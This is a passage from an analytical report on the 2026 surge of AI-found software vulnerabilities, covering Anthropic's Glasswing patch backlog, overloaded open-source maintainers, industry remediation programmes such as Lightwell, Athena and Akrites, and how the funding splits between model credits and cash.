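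In the 164 days between the two dates, Anthropic added 3,491 reports, about 650 a month, and maintainers released 532 more patches, about 100 a month. The number of reports without a patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, although the share with a patch rose from 6 to 12 per cent. At 100 patches a month, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear that backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

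Part of the gap is a delay. Maintainers customarily have 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public, and in May Anthropic expected many more patches to land soon. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counts 421 patches on the dashboard in early September. More than half of the reports in Anthropic's public records by November were added after that count, which left many maintainers little time to act on them.

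The delay can't explain all the missing patches. By 2 November, every report in the May total was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from those reports, 967 of the 1,596 would still have had no patch. Not all 967 are real flaws, because most of the May reports were sent out unchecked and Anthropic has since removed many duplicates.

The unchecked reports can't explain the whole gap. Even if every patch had gone to one of the 1,862 checked reports, two-thirds of those would still have no patch. The checked reports alone grew by about 260 a month, more than twice the rate of patches.

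Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell between October and November because Anthropic stopped counting many reported findings that had turned out to duplicate its others. According to KIberblick, Anthropic put the number of unchecked reports at nearly 5,000 in early October. In November it put the number at 3,225. Maintainers had received the duplicates too, which also take time to read, so the figure of 5,087 understates how much reading the programme has caused.

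The figure of 4,458 open reports probably overstates the number of dangerous flaws still waiting for a patch. Anthropic has no separate count of reports that maintainers rejected, so the total may include some of those. It may also include flaws that maintainers fixed without announcing it, because Anthropic learns of these fixes only by searching for the patches itself. "Patched" means only that the project has released a fix, which Anthropic says doesn't guarantee that many users have installed it.

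### Why VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. Most entries show little more than a hash, a string of characters calculated from the text of the finding. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text is the one Anthropic committed to.

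This partly answers the security writer Bruce Schneier's objection to the May figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. A hash can later prove that Anthropic had described a flaw by a certain date, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

On 9 November, VulnCheck used the ledger to argue that Anthropic's programme was failing. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixed flaws out of 37,966 findings, with only 15 new fixes in the two months since Garrity's September count. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data, but its individual numbers match Anthropic's records.

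The dashboard figure of 629 includes every reported flaw that has since been patched, whether or not the maintainer replied. The ledger lists only 217 of these as fixed, a label Anthropic's glossary doesn't define. The gap probably exists partly because Anthropic withholds details from the ledger until the disclosure window closes, typically about 45 days after a patch. That delay can't explain the whole gap, because the dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September and the ledger still listed only 217 fixes eight weeks later. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, and it has lagged from the beginning. Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that it listed 27 fixes in June, when Anthropic had already cited 88 published advisories.

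The higher figure is therefore the better estimate of how many patches exist. VulnCheck's own research supports this. Garrity has found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and projects usually publish a CVE record along with the fix. The two counts don't cover exactly the same flaws, since he also searches sources outside the ledger. For the two months from September, the dashboard shows 208 new patches, while VulnCheck counted 15. Even 208 is small compared with the roughly 2,800 reports added to the ledger in the same period.

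VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600. Anthropic labels a finding a "duplicate" when it repeats another of its own, so the rise is evidence of poor sorting at Anthropic. Garrity takes it as confirmation of his warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But if somebody else already knew about a flaw, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn, and there were only 419 withdrawals for all reasons combined. Garrity's September count contains better evidence for his warning, because it includes 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

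Another error makes Anthropic look slower at reporting flaws than it was. In an Infosecurity article, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) counts 5,276 findings in the ledger after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, and says the 4,866 still awaiting fixes from maintainers are "almost 13%" of them. They are 92 per cent of the 5,276, and 13 per cent of all 37,966 candidates. Poireault also describes all 5,276 as validated, although most of the reports had gone out without an outside check. Anthropic had reported nearly everything in its ledger, with only 193 entries still waiting, and fixing the reported flaws was up to the maintainers.

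### Maintainers under load

The number of security reports a project must assess can grow quickly, as it has for curl, a tool that many other programs use to transfer data. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), counted three or four reports a week for a security team of seven. Assessing one took from a few hours to several days and usually involved several people, and only a small fraction turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In October 2026 he was receiving about ten reports a day, or 70 a week, roughly 20 times the earlier number, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

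The curl team corrected 18 flaws in a June release, then the most in any curl update, SecurityWeek reported. A release on 14 October corrected 22 more. The team published it a few weeks earlier than planned because one report had revealed a serious flaw. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that the project rated "high", as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Ten days after that release, the team had 13 more confirmed flaws on its list.

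Fixing more flaws did not relieve the pressure on curl's maintainers. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, writes that all the key maintainers feel overloaded and "brought to the brink of what we can muster". Since 26 October, the project has therefore asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Over 90 per cent of reports in recent years were rated below high severity, so most of the work can now be done in public, where anyone can help to assess a report or write the advisory. Attackers can also read about the minor flaws before a fix exists, but the project evidently thinks that this harms its users less than an exhausted team would.

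Some of this load came from programmes meant to help. In June a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl as part of a cooperation with OpenAI and delivered 22 issues. At the time curl treated one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. In November curl received its first email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers the model's findings without human review. The email listed 45 suspected vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, and 23 ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

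By the time VulnCheck published its count, curl had made 34 of the 45 reports public. It had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and still had nine to assess, so it had rejected about three-quarters of the reports it had decided on. Anthropic's rate of 94.2 per cent is compatible with this because it covers findings that outside firms had already reviewed, most of them more serious. In an early test of the scanner, professional testers assessed 97 findings rated high or critical and judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but duplicates and one invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

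Curl had asked for the scan, and Stenberg thinks someone else with a capable model would probably have reported the same flaws. Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports and have capacity to spare, and a project can pause the reports or leave. These conditions are sensible, but a team that joins takes over the checking that Anthropic lacked the people to do. Curl joined in the same month that Stenberg described the project as struggling to survive.

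Other large projects describe a similar rise in reports. The team behind OpenSSL, the encryption library, received about nine reports and enquiries a month before the surge and about 70 by August, according to Poireault. In May Linus Torvalds, who founded the Linux operating system, said that the private security mailing list for its core had become "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed researchers who used the same AI tools and so reported the same flaws. That month Anthropic said that several maintainers had said they were severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to slow its reports so that they had time to design patches.

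AI reports of software flaws have improved, but handling them is still a problem. Early ones were mostly worthless, and in January curl stopped paying for reported flaws because of them. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says the change came in the spring of 2026, when maintainers began to receive large numbers of reports about genuine flaws. A genuine flaw needs a decision and often a patch, so a good report can take more time to handle than a bad one.

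A good report can also save time. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, quoted by Help Net Security, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He said they were especially good when they came with a working exploit, because an engineer could verify the flaw right away. If such reports cut the checking time in the imaginary project from two hours to 30 minutes each, its volunteers could check ten reports in five hours and spend 15 hours a week on fixes, enough to fix three of every four real flaws reported.

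Severity ratings don't yet save maintainers much time. Maintainers would like to start with the worst flaws, but Claude's ratings often differ from their own, so they still have to read the reports. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent, according to Garrity. The outside firms agreed with Claude far more often, giving the same rating in 88 per cent of cases. That comparison covers only 1,868 findings that had reached the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws when it reports. In May, before such a selection, reviewers had confirmed 62 per cent of the model's high and critical ratings. Anthropic attributes the maintainers' lower ratings to rules specific to each project, which the model's ratings don't reflect.

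### Do more reports make anyone safer?

These figures support a wider criticism of the joint efforts of 2026. Reports of flaws are growing faster than fixes, and an unfixed flaw is a danger once someone has found it. The calls, pledges and access schemes put more people and models to work finding flaws but add few people who can fix them. They may therefore leave software no safer, and may even take maintainers away from more useful work. Garrity makes part of this argument, writing that the burden of triage is shifting onto the maintainers Glasswing promised to help.

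The claim that flaws are being reported faster than they are fixed is well supported for open-source projects with small teams, but much weaker for companies that repair their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its code scanner, Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by 22 May. Anthropic attributes the difference to these customers owning the code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure. It also reported that a release from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. But Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws these companies found, so outsiders can't tell whether they are keeping up. The public figures also leave out flaws that Glasswing's partners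 fix in their own products without announcing them.

It is harder to say how dangerous the unfixed flaws are. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws whose CVE records credit Anthropic. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that lets a visitor read the site's database without logging in. The low number is a reason not to be alarmed, but it is weaker evidence about the 4,458 open reports, because the details of most of them are still secret, while the 442 flaws have a public record and usually a patch. More attacks may also come later, as with the 2024 PHP flaw on Windows servers, which drew mass attacks more than half a year after its fix.

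Critics can't fully rely on the low number, because if attackers have little interest in these flaws, a long list of unfixed ones is less dangerous than the criticism assumes. They can still complain that maintainers spend scarce hours on flaws that hardly matter. Curl's experience partly supports that complaint, since most of its reports fell below "high" severity. But the flaw that led curl to bring forward its October release also arrived as a report, and somebody had to read the reports to find it. Stenberg rejects the common advice to ignore poor AI reports.

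Supporters of large-scale searching reply that attackers would find the flaws anyway. Torvalds' duplicates, the 18 flaws that were already fixed when Anthropic reported them, and the three teams that reported the PHP flaw within two weeks all suggest that people with similar tools find similar flaws. If so, a report at least gives the maintainer a chance to fix the flaw first. This argument is convincing for serious flaws, but it is weaker as a reason to add more searchers, because each new team using the same model will tend to report flaws the maintainers already know about. There is no good estimate of how much attackers' and defenders' findings overlap, since attackers don't publish theirs.

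AI may ease the limits on remediation by writing fixes too. OSS Scanner proposes a patch when it has one, and Claude Security suggests one for each finding, though SecurityWeek reports that a human must approve every fix before it goes into use. When an outsider submits a patch to an open-source project, reviewing and approving it is much of the work. AI-assisted changes submitted to curl rose steeply in the autumn of 2026, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had produced. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

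In the imaginary project, a model that halved the time for each fix would change nothing at ten reports a week, because checking would still take all 20 hours. The model would have to shorten the checking as well, which reports with working exploits seem to do at OpenSSL. KIberblick's small search programme offers some further support. It checked each of its 120 findings in 15 projects and attached proof before reporting them, and it says that maintainers have fixed 80 per cent. Anthropic sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and only 12 per cent have been patched. Both programmes averaged seven or eight reports per project, so the average load can't explain the difference. KIberblick credits its checking, which is plausible, but it is judging its own work, doesn't give the age of its reports, and may have chosen projects that respond quickly.

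Patch the Planet and Akrites both supply engineers, so it is too broad to say that joint efforts add no one to fix flaws. That claim fits trusted access and subsidised models better, because they leave most of the fixing to the recipient's own staff.

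## What software providers have undertaken to fix

Few organisations can repair the open-source software they run, so most rely on a provider, which may be the project itself, a distributor such as Red Hat, or a company that sells repaired copies. In 2026 several groups of providers promised to take on more of this work. Their promises differ most in which versions the providers will repair and who gets the repaired copies first.

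### From one correction to many packages

Writing the fix can be the smallest part of a provider's job. In October 2026, Linux developers fixed a critical flaw by changing four lines of code, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The flaw dated from version 4.4, released in 2016. Corrected versions of Linux appeared in mid-October, but on 31 October two of the main distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their systems as vulnerable, with fixes in progress. Red Hat had published a firewall rule as an interim safeguard.

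Distributors need this extra time because most of them ship an older version for years so that customers' programs keep working. They copy individual corrections into that version, which is called backporting. An engineer has to check whether the old code contains the same mistake, rewrite the correction if the surrounding code has changed, and test that nothing else breaks. The provider then builds an installable package and adds a digital signature, which lets the customer's computer verify who made the package and that nobody has altered it since. The package then goes into a repository, the online store where customers' computers get updates.

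Customers would not need backports if they always upgraded to the newest version. Brian Gracely, who works on product strategy at Red Hat, told Cyber Magazine (2026) that a forced major upgrade is one of three bad choices for a company with a flaw in old software. The upgrade removes the flaw, but it can break the company's own programs and require extensive testing. Red Hat has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells backports, but the many PHP sites still on unsupported versions support Gracely's point.

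Some flaws exist only in old versions, because the project has since rewritten the faulty code. Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* explains that many of these flaws never get a CVE number, which nearly all scanning tools rely on, so a company that still runs the old version gets no warning. Chainguard, which sells hardened copies of open-source software, publishes its own machine-readable records of such flaws so that scanners can find them.

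### One request through Lightwell

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Lightwell in May 2026 and began selling it in two forms in July. Lightwell Network is a subscription to a catalogue of repaired libraries, the ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs. Tarre (2026), in *IBM & Red Hat launch Lightwell for open source fixes*, reported that the catalogue had more than 6,500 packages at launch. Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier also lets customers report a flaw and request a fix.

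Infosecurity Magazine describes seven steps between such a request and the installed fix. Suppose a bank's security team uses an AI model to find a flaw in a four-year-old version of a Java library that the bank's payment system depends on. The bank reports the flaw, naming the package and the version. Red Hat assesses how serious the flaw is, whether it affects that version and what to do about it. Its engineers then write a patch for that exact version and check with the public project that the fix is technically acceptable there.

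Red Hat then builds the corrected library on its own machines, signs it, and includes a statement of how it made the package. The bank's programmers don't have to repeat this work. If their build tools are already connected to Red Hat's repository, the tools fetch the corrected library the next time they build the payment system, usually with little or no change to the bank's own code. The bank still has to put the new build into service itself.

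Red Hat's *Patch delivery lifecycle* gives a different order for Lightwell Network. Customers receive and deploy the repaired library before Red Hat submits the patch to the public project, and public disclosure comes last. Because a repaired library reveals the flaw, as the PHP fix did, more people could learn of it during the subscribers' head start, while everyone else's software still has it.

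Red Hat repaired more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries between June and October, Infosecurity Magazine reports. That is about 100 a month, roughly the rate at which open-source projects released patches for flaws Anthropic reported from May to November. This is a substantial addition, although the two groups of flaws may overlap, and the magazine doesn't report how many of Red Hat's fixes the public projects accepted.

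The number of fixes is a better guide to Lightwell's capacity than the number of engineers or the 5 billion dollars that IBM and Red Hat have committed. The two companies cite 20,000 engineers, which would be 50 for each of the 400 flaws. But IBM lists much other work for them, such as helping to maintain public projects and preparing releases, and it seems unlikely that all 20,000 work on Lightwell full time.

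### Five programmes compared

Poireault counted five industry programmes for open-source security that appeared within a few months of each other, the first of which was Lightwell. Chainguard launched Athena in June, and the Linux Foundation launched Akrites later that month. FINOS, the Linux Foundation's branch for the financial sector, also announced the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) in June. Nvidia started the Open Secure AI Alliance in July.

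| Programme | Members | Promise | Who receives the fixes | Return to the public project | Results to date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat; 11 banks and card companies as early adopters | Fixes for the exact library versions that customers run | Subscribers | Red Hat submits its patches and works to get them merged | Over 400 new flaws repaired by October |
| Athena | 28 organisations in November, including Chainguard, Cisco and JPMorganChase | Pool findings, write fixes in private, block attacks until disclosure | Members up to 30 days early; Chainguard's customers on disclosure day; everyone, if only old versions have the flaw | Through Akrites, if the newest version has the flaw | 2,000 patches at launch; disclosures since 28 September |
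| Akrites | 19 founding organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | A shared response team, one disclosure process, care of abandoned projects | Everyone who uses the newest version | Yes, this is its purpose | Thousands of reports received by August; no known count of fixes |
| OSERA | Citi, Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley, NatWest, RBC and suppliers | Shared backports for financial firms | Pilot banks first; packages now on offer | An "upstream-aware" approach | Four Java frameworks repaired in the pilot |
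| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 35, including Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco | Open tools for securing AI and for repairing and disclosing flaws | Anyone can use the open tools | Builds on Akrites | Tools and draft guidelines; no known count of fixes |

**Athena** resembles a mutual aid scheme with a commercial service attached. Members submit flaws they have found using AI models, Chainguard removes duplicates and writes fixes, and members can install the repaired copies while the flaws are still secret. Chainguard also passes details to security companies that filter traffic for others. Akamai, one of them, tested the flaws it received and reported that its web firewall already blocked the relevant attacks for which it had working examples. Its customers didn't have to do anything, which helps organisations that can't patch quickly. But a web firewall can block only attacks that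 pass through it.

Athena began disclosing flaws to non-members later than promised. When the programme started in mid-June, Chainguard's chief, Dan Lorenc, said the first disclosures would come "in about a month", according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. They began on 28 September. If the 2,000 patches Athena had at launch were for undisclosed flaws, some of those flaws stayed private for more than three months, much longer than the 30-day head start that Chainguard now says members get.

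Athena's totals are hard to interpret. In July Chainguard said it had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities. In late November Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* reported 21,175 "validated zero days", or previously unknown flaws. If both figures come from the same pool, at most about half of the submissions were real and new, because more must have arrived after July. Chainguard doesn't publish how many of these flaws it has fixed since the launch.

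**Akrites** makes the broadest promise of the five. Its founding letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, commits its signers to return fixes to each project and to look after critical packages that nobody maintains any more. They also say they will measure success "in patch deployment, not publication", which is a more demanding measure than any the August signers proposed. Akrites' signers commit engineers, expertise and money but don't state amounts.

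According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, each Akrites member must lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee, so the 19 founding organisations would provide between 19 and 190 engineers. Even 190 would be few compared with the 680 projects that had received reports from Anthropic alone by November. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of Akrites, said in August that he had already received thousands of reports and that about 30 per cent were duplicates.

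Robinson expected the platform to open in September. There seems to be no public confirmation that it did, and no figure for delivered fixes. In late November Chainguard, one of the main backers of Akrites, still wrote that it "is spinning up" its response team. Akrites may be doing useful work in secret, as it must while flaws are unfixed, but some finished repairs should be visible after five months. The delay also affects Athena, which relies on Akrites for the last step, getting a fix into the public project.

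Some of the people who already handle undisclosed flaws were wary of Akrites. In August Albert Veli wrote on a security mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) that Akrites sounded similar to the private list where Linux distributors prepare fixes, and warned that parallel processes would fragment the community. Others objected to the phrase "maintainer of last resort", which could suggest that large companies planned to take over projects. David A. Wheeler replied, in a message also archived by Openwall, that the role applies only where a package has no active maintainer. That limit protects volunteers from a takeover, but it also means Akrites has not promised to step in where a maintainer is active but exhausted, as at curl.

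**OSERA** began with a practical test involving Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada and TD Bank Group, according to The Paypers' *FINOS announces plan to launch open source resiliency alliance*. The software company Moderne used its automated tool to repair old versions of four Java frameworks, and the banks fetched the results from a repository hosted by FINOS, according to Compare the Cloud's *Six global banks complete open source security pilot*. The banks have a convincing reason to pool the work, because they use largely the same components and versions and would otherwise each pay to fix the same flaw.

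OSERA's organisers seem aware that this is not enough. In *Introducing OSERA*, Katz and Baran said that private fixes help but that "the ecosystem needs an open operating model". Katz is a managing director at Morgan Stanley, and Baran sells Moderne's products. The alliance describes itself as vendor-neutral, so it will have to show that other suppliers can compete for the work. By autumn OSERA listed repaired packages as available and said it was addressing new flaws every day.

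**The Open Secure AI Alliance** focuses least on repair. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* promises to "remediate and disclose vulnerabilities using open technologies", but members have so far contributed mostly tools. Nvidia released a framework that makes AI agents easier to test and audit, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). Visa contributed software that helps teams find flaws and check repairs, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Such tools could help many maintainers at little cost, but someone still has to use them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not founding members, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*, although all three belong to Akrites.

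### Patches drafted by AI

Lightwell and Akrites both rely on AI models to write some of the fixes. Red Hat says that every AI-drafted patch goes through automated tests and human review before customers get it. Akrites plans to use models to draft patches and sort out duplicate reports. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, by contrast, sends maintainers its proposed patches unreviewed, and the published test of the scanner covered its findings but not its patches.

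In a report on open source in finance published at the end of August, the Linux Foundation (2026) estimates that two-thirds to three-quarters of AI-generated patches yield "production-grade" fixes. The estimate is encouraging but calls for caution, because it concerns banks that run open models in their own sealed environments and comes from a report that also recommends OSERA. A fix that suits one bank may not suit a public project, which has to consider everyone who uses the code.

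Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to write a fix and two hours to review one drafted by a model. If two in three drafts are good, the engineer spends two hours reviewing each draft and another ten writing a replacement for each bad one, for an average of about 5.3 hours per fix. If three in four are good, the average falls to 4.5 hours. Even at the lower success rate, the drafts save time as long as a review takes less than about 6.7 hours.

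The example assumes that the reviewer catches every bad draft. A bad patch that gets through may leave the flaw open or break programs that worked before, as PHP's developers feared. It also matters who reviews the drafts. Red Hat pays its own staff to discard the ones that fail, but with OSS Scanner the volunteer maintainer does this, and curl has already had to limit how many proposals it takes from each contributor.

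None of the five programmes seems to publish the share of AI-written patches that maintainers accept. The nearest figure is from Chainguard, which wrote in July that only about 6 per cent of the findings from "one major program" had led to a fix in the public project. Chainguard doesn't name the programme, but the share of Anthropic's reports that had a patch in May was also 6 per cent. Chainguard estimated that coordinated disclosure under real pressure might reach half of the projects at best, because many maintainers are unreachable, burned out or no longer involved.

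In mid-October, OpenAI ran an unreleased model over the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and reproduced 1,700 suspected bugs in a ten-day search, Hackaday reports. OpenAI says it is working with the kernel's developers to report the bugs and submit patches, starting with the most critical. During the same ten days, other contributors patched more than 100 serious kernel flaws. At that rate, 1,700 more patches would take the kernel's developers nearly six months, even if they did nothing else. Linux has far more developers than most open-source projects, but they will still have to review whatever OpenAI sends.

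### New capacity, but for whom?

These programmes supply some of the capacity that the August letter only asked for. Red Hat has repaired flaws, Athena had 2,000 patches within its first weeks, and the OSERA pilot produced packages that banks could install. The letter's signers offered no such results in August, though many, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Red Hat, take part in at least one of the programmes.

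Most of this capacity serves paying customers first. Red Hat calls the two Lightwell services "commercial offerings", and the premium one started with financial firms. IBM and Red Hat plan to extend the premium service to government, health care and telecommunications, but access will stay limited to qualified organisations because each sector has its own legal and disclosure rules, according to Technology Decisions' *Red Hat, IBM launch open source threat remediation tool*. OSERA serves banks, and Athena serves its members and then Chainguard's customers. A hospital or small software supplier that runs the same old Java library gets Lightwell's fix only if it subscribes or the public project publishes the fix.

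Selling repairs to old software is an established practice and not unfair in itself. FOSS Force compares Lightwell Network to TuxCare, which has sold such repairs for years to customers whose software has passed its support date. The customers' fees pay engineers who would otherwise not be doing this work, and some of the results reach everyone. But the older services mostly dealt with flaws that were already public. When a provider repairs a secret flaw for its subscribers, other users don't know that they are exposed. Subscribers are then paying for protection during the most dangerous period, and a leak from any of them would increase the danger for everyone else.

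Free fixes also tend to be less useful to the organisations that most need them. Akrites promises fixes for the newest version. When only old versions have the flaw, Chainguard makes patch files available to everyone on disclosure day. But a patch file only changes the source code, so a hospital would need someone to apply it, rebuild the library and test the result. Lightwell's subscribers get the finished package. Red Hat offers its backported patches to the public projects, but a project that no longer maintains the old version may have nowhere to put them.

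The memberships of these bodies overlap heavily, so the complaint that rival bodies have split up the work is only partly right. JPMorganChase is in Lightwell, Athena and Akrites; Morgan Stanley is in Lightwell, Athena and OSERA; and Red Hat has joined both Akrites and Nvidia's alliance. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites and is the parent of FINOS. Athena hands its finished fixes to Akrites, so on paper the two are stages in one process.

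The programmes are most likely to duplicate each other's repairs in old versions of software. Lightwell, Athena and OSERA all repair old versions, and both Lightwell and OSERA began with Java libraries. Akrites concentrates on the newest version, so it doesn't remove this overlap. A bank that belongs to several programmes could report the same flaw to each and get back different patches for the same library. Chainguard warns that companies will "quietly fork the same critical dependencies", leaving nobody sure what has been fixed. Chainguard's own private copies are such forks until the flaws are disclosed, and so are Red Hat's. After disclosure, a shared public list of the old versions each programme has repaired would reduce the problem with little effort. The US government has started its own clearinghouse, which could either supply such a list or become a sixth place to send reports.

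## Funding: credits, cash and who pays

The main sums companies announced for cyber defense in 2026 total more than $6 billion. Less than $20 million of that is cash for the people and foundations that maintain open-source software. Nearly all the rest is free or discounted use of AI models, or money that IBM and Red Hat are putting into a service they sell.

### What a thousand dollars buys

Usage credits are prepaid use of a company's AI models, given instead of cash. Suppose a day of a maintainer's work costs 1,000 dollars. A project that gets 1,000 dollars in cash can pay for that day and use it for whatever is most urgent, such as checking reports or preparing a release. At the price Anthropic set in April 2026, the same sum in credits for Claude Mythos Preview covers 20 million tokens of input and four million of output. That is enough to search a lot of code and draft some patches,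 but the credits can't pay anyone to review them.

The same job costs 320 dollars at the price of the newer Mythos 5.2, so a given amount of credit buys more work as models get cheaper. Falling prices also make donated credits hard to value. The donor counts them at list price, but running the model probably costs the donor less, unless it is short of computing power and has to turn away paying customers.

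Credits can still save maintainers work if the finder uses them before sending a report. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, and its owner Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Each project then had an average of 16 or 17 reports to deal with and didn't have to sort through the raw findings first.

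Many package registries, which host the libraries that programmers' tools download, depend on donated computing credits and have teams of only two or three people, according to ITPro's *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) expects flaws found by AI to cause a three- to fivefold rise in the number of new versions that projects publish, all of which the registries have to distribute. In 2026, GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others signed a statement asking companies to help pay for registries. ITPro calls it a pledge, but it commits no registry to particular prices or terms, and ITPro mentions no sum from any signer.

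Some companies commit money to their own products. IBM and Red Hat described their $5 billion for Lightwell, which they will sell through subscriptions, as a commitment to securing open-source software, and called their engineering staff "a source of market differentiation". At $1,000 a day and 250 working days a year, $5 billion would employ the 20,000 engineers they mention for one year. They didn't state in the announcement over what period they would spend the money or how much of it is new. This kind of spending may well repair more software per dollar than credits do, because it pays engineers to finish the fixes, but subscribers get those fixes first.

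### What companies announced in 2026

| Date | Who pays, and for whom | Sum in US dollars | Kind | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Anthropic, for the Python Software Foundation | 1.5 million over two years | Cash | Security of Python and its package registry; the foundation's core work |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI, for defenders | 10 million | Credits | Use of OpenAI's models |
| March | Seven AI and technology firms, for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | 12.5 million | Cash | Grants to open-source projects |
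| April | Anthropic, for Glasswing participants | Up to 100 million | Credits | Finding and fixing flaws with Mythos Preview |
| April | Anthropic, for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF (2.5 million) and the Apache Software Foundation (1.5 million) | 4 million | Cash | Helping maintainers respond to AI |
| May | IBM and Red Hat, for Lightwell | 5 billion | Own product | Repaired libraries for subscribers |
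| August | Anthropic, for organisations that help maintainers | 35 million | Credits | Patching, automation and new security methods |
| September | OpenAI, for utilities, local governments and other defenders | 1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support | Use of Daybreak |
| September | Partners of the OpenJS Foundation, for JavaScript projects | At least 100,000 a year each | Cash, some of it possibly in kind | Half for bug bounties, half for maintainers |
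| October | Sentry, for maintainers and foundations | 1 million | Cash | No fixed purpose |

The table probably counts some money twice. The Linux Foundation (2026) named Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI as donors of the 12.5 million dollars it announced in March. Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind, so the donors are five corporate groups, and an equal split would be 2.5 million dollars each. Anthropic says it gave exactly that sum to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the same foundation, so its April gift is probably its share of the March one. If so, the cash comes to about 16.5 million dollars, excluding the OpenJS scheme, whose total is unpublished. Anthropic has offered about 25 dollars in credits for every dollar in cash.

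Most of the cash goes through intermediaries. Grants from Alpha-Omega, an initiative within the Linux Foundation, have paid for full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools over the past four years, according to AWS. One grant went to the PHP Foundation. Another, of 250,000 dollars, went to the Apache Software Foundation, which combined it with 1.5 million from Anthropic to start a "Responsible AI" initiative. Together, the two contributions cover less than a fifth of the 10 million dollars the foundation wants to raise for this work over at least three years. It plans to use Anthropic's donation for its build systems, security processes and other shared services. Projects need these to release a fix, but the listed uses don't include paying maintainers to write one.

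In the August letter, AI developers agreed that companies like them should provide "significant funding". The largest commitment from any of them since then is OpenAI's $1 billion, which consists of access, training and support. Anthropic committed its $35 million six days before the letter. Anthropic lists patching flaws in widely used projects as the fund's first aim, but the fund provides credits, so recipients need their own engineers to do the patching.

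The scheme announced on 25 September by the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects such as Node.js, comes closer to paying for repair. Partners contribute at least 100,000 dollars a year, and the foundation splits the pool equally between rewards for people who find flaws and payments to maintainers for patching and release work. The scheme started with two partners, the security companies Socket and Aikido. If both paid the minimum in cash, maintainers would receive 100,000 dollars a year, or 100 days of work at the rate assumed above. The foundation argues that it needs to fund both, because rewards alone create a backlog and flaws go undiscovered without them. The case for rewards was stronger before 2026. Companies now search open-source code with AI at their own expense, so a larger share for maintainers would probably do more good.

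### What the open reports would cost to fix

On 2 November, 4,458 of the reports Anthropic had sent to open-source maintainers had no patch. The cost of dealing with them depends on the daily rate for the work and how many days each report takes. The table uses a rate of 1,000 dollars for an eight-hour day. It applies the same assumptions to a year of new reports at 650 a month, the rate at which Anthropic added them between May and November.

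| Effort per report | 4,458 open reports | A year of new reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking only, two hours | 1.1 million dollars | 2 million dollars |
| Checking only, eight hours | 4.5 million | 7.8 million |
| Checking and fixing, two days | 8.9 million | 15.6 million |
| Checking and fixing, ten days | 44.6 million | 78 million |

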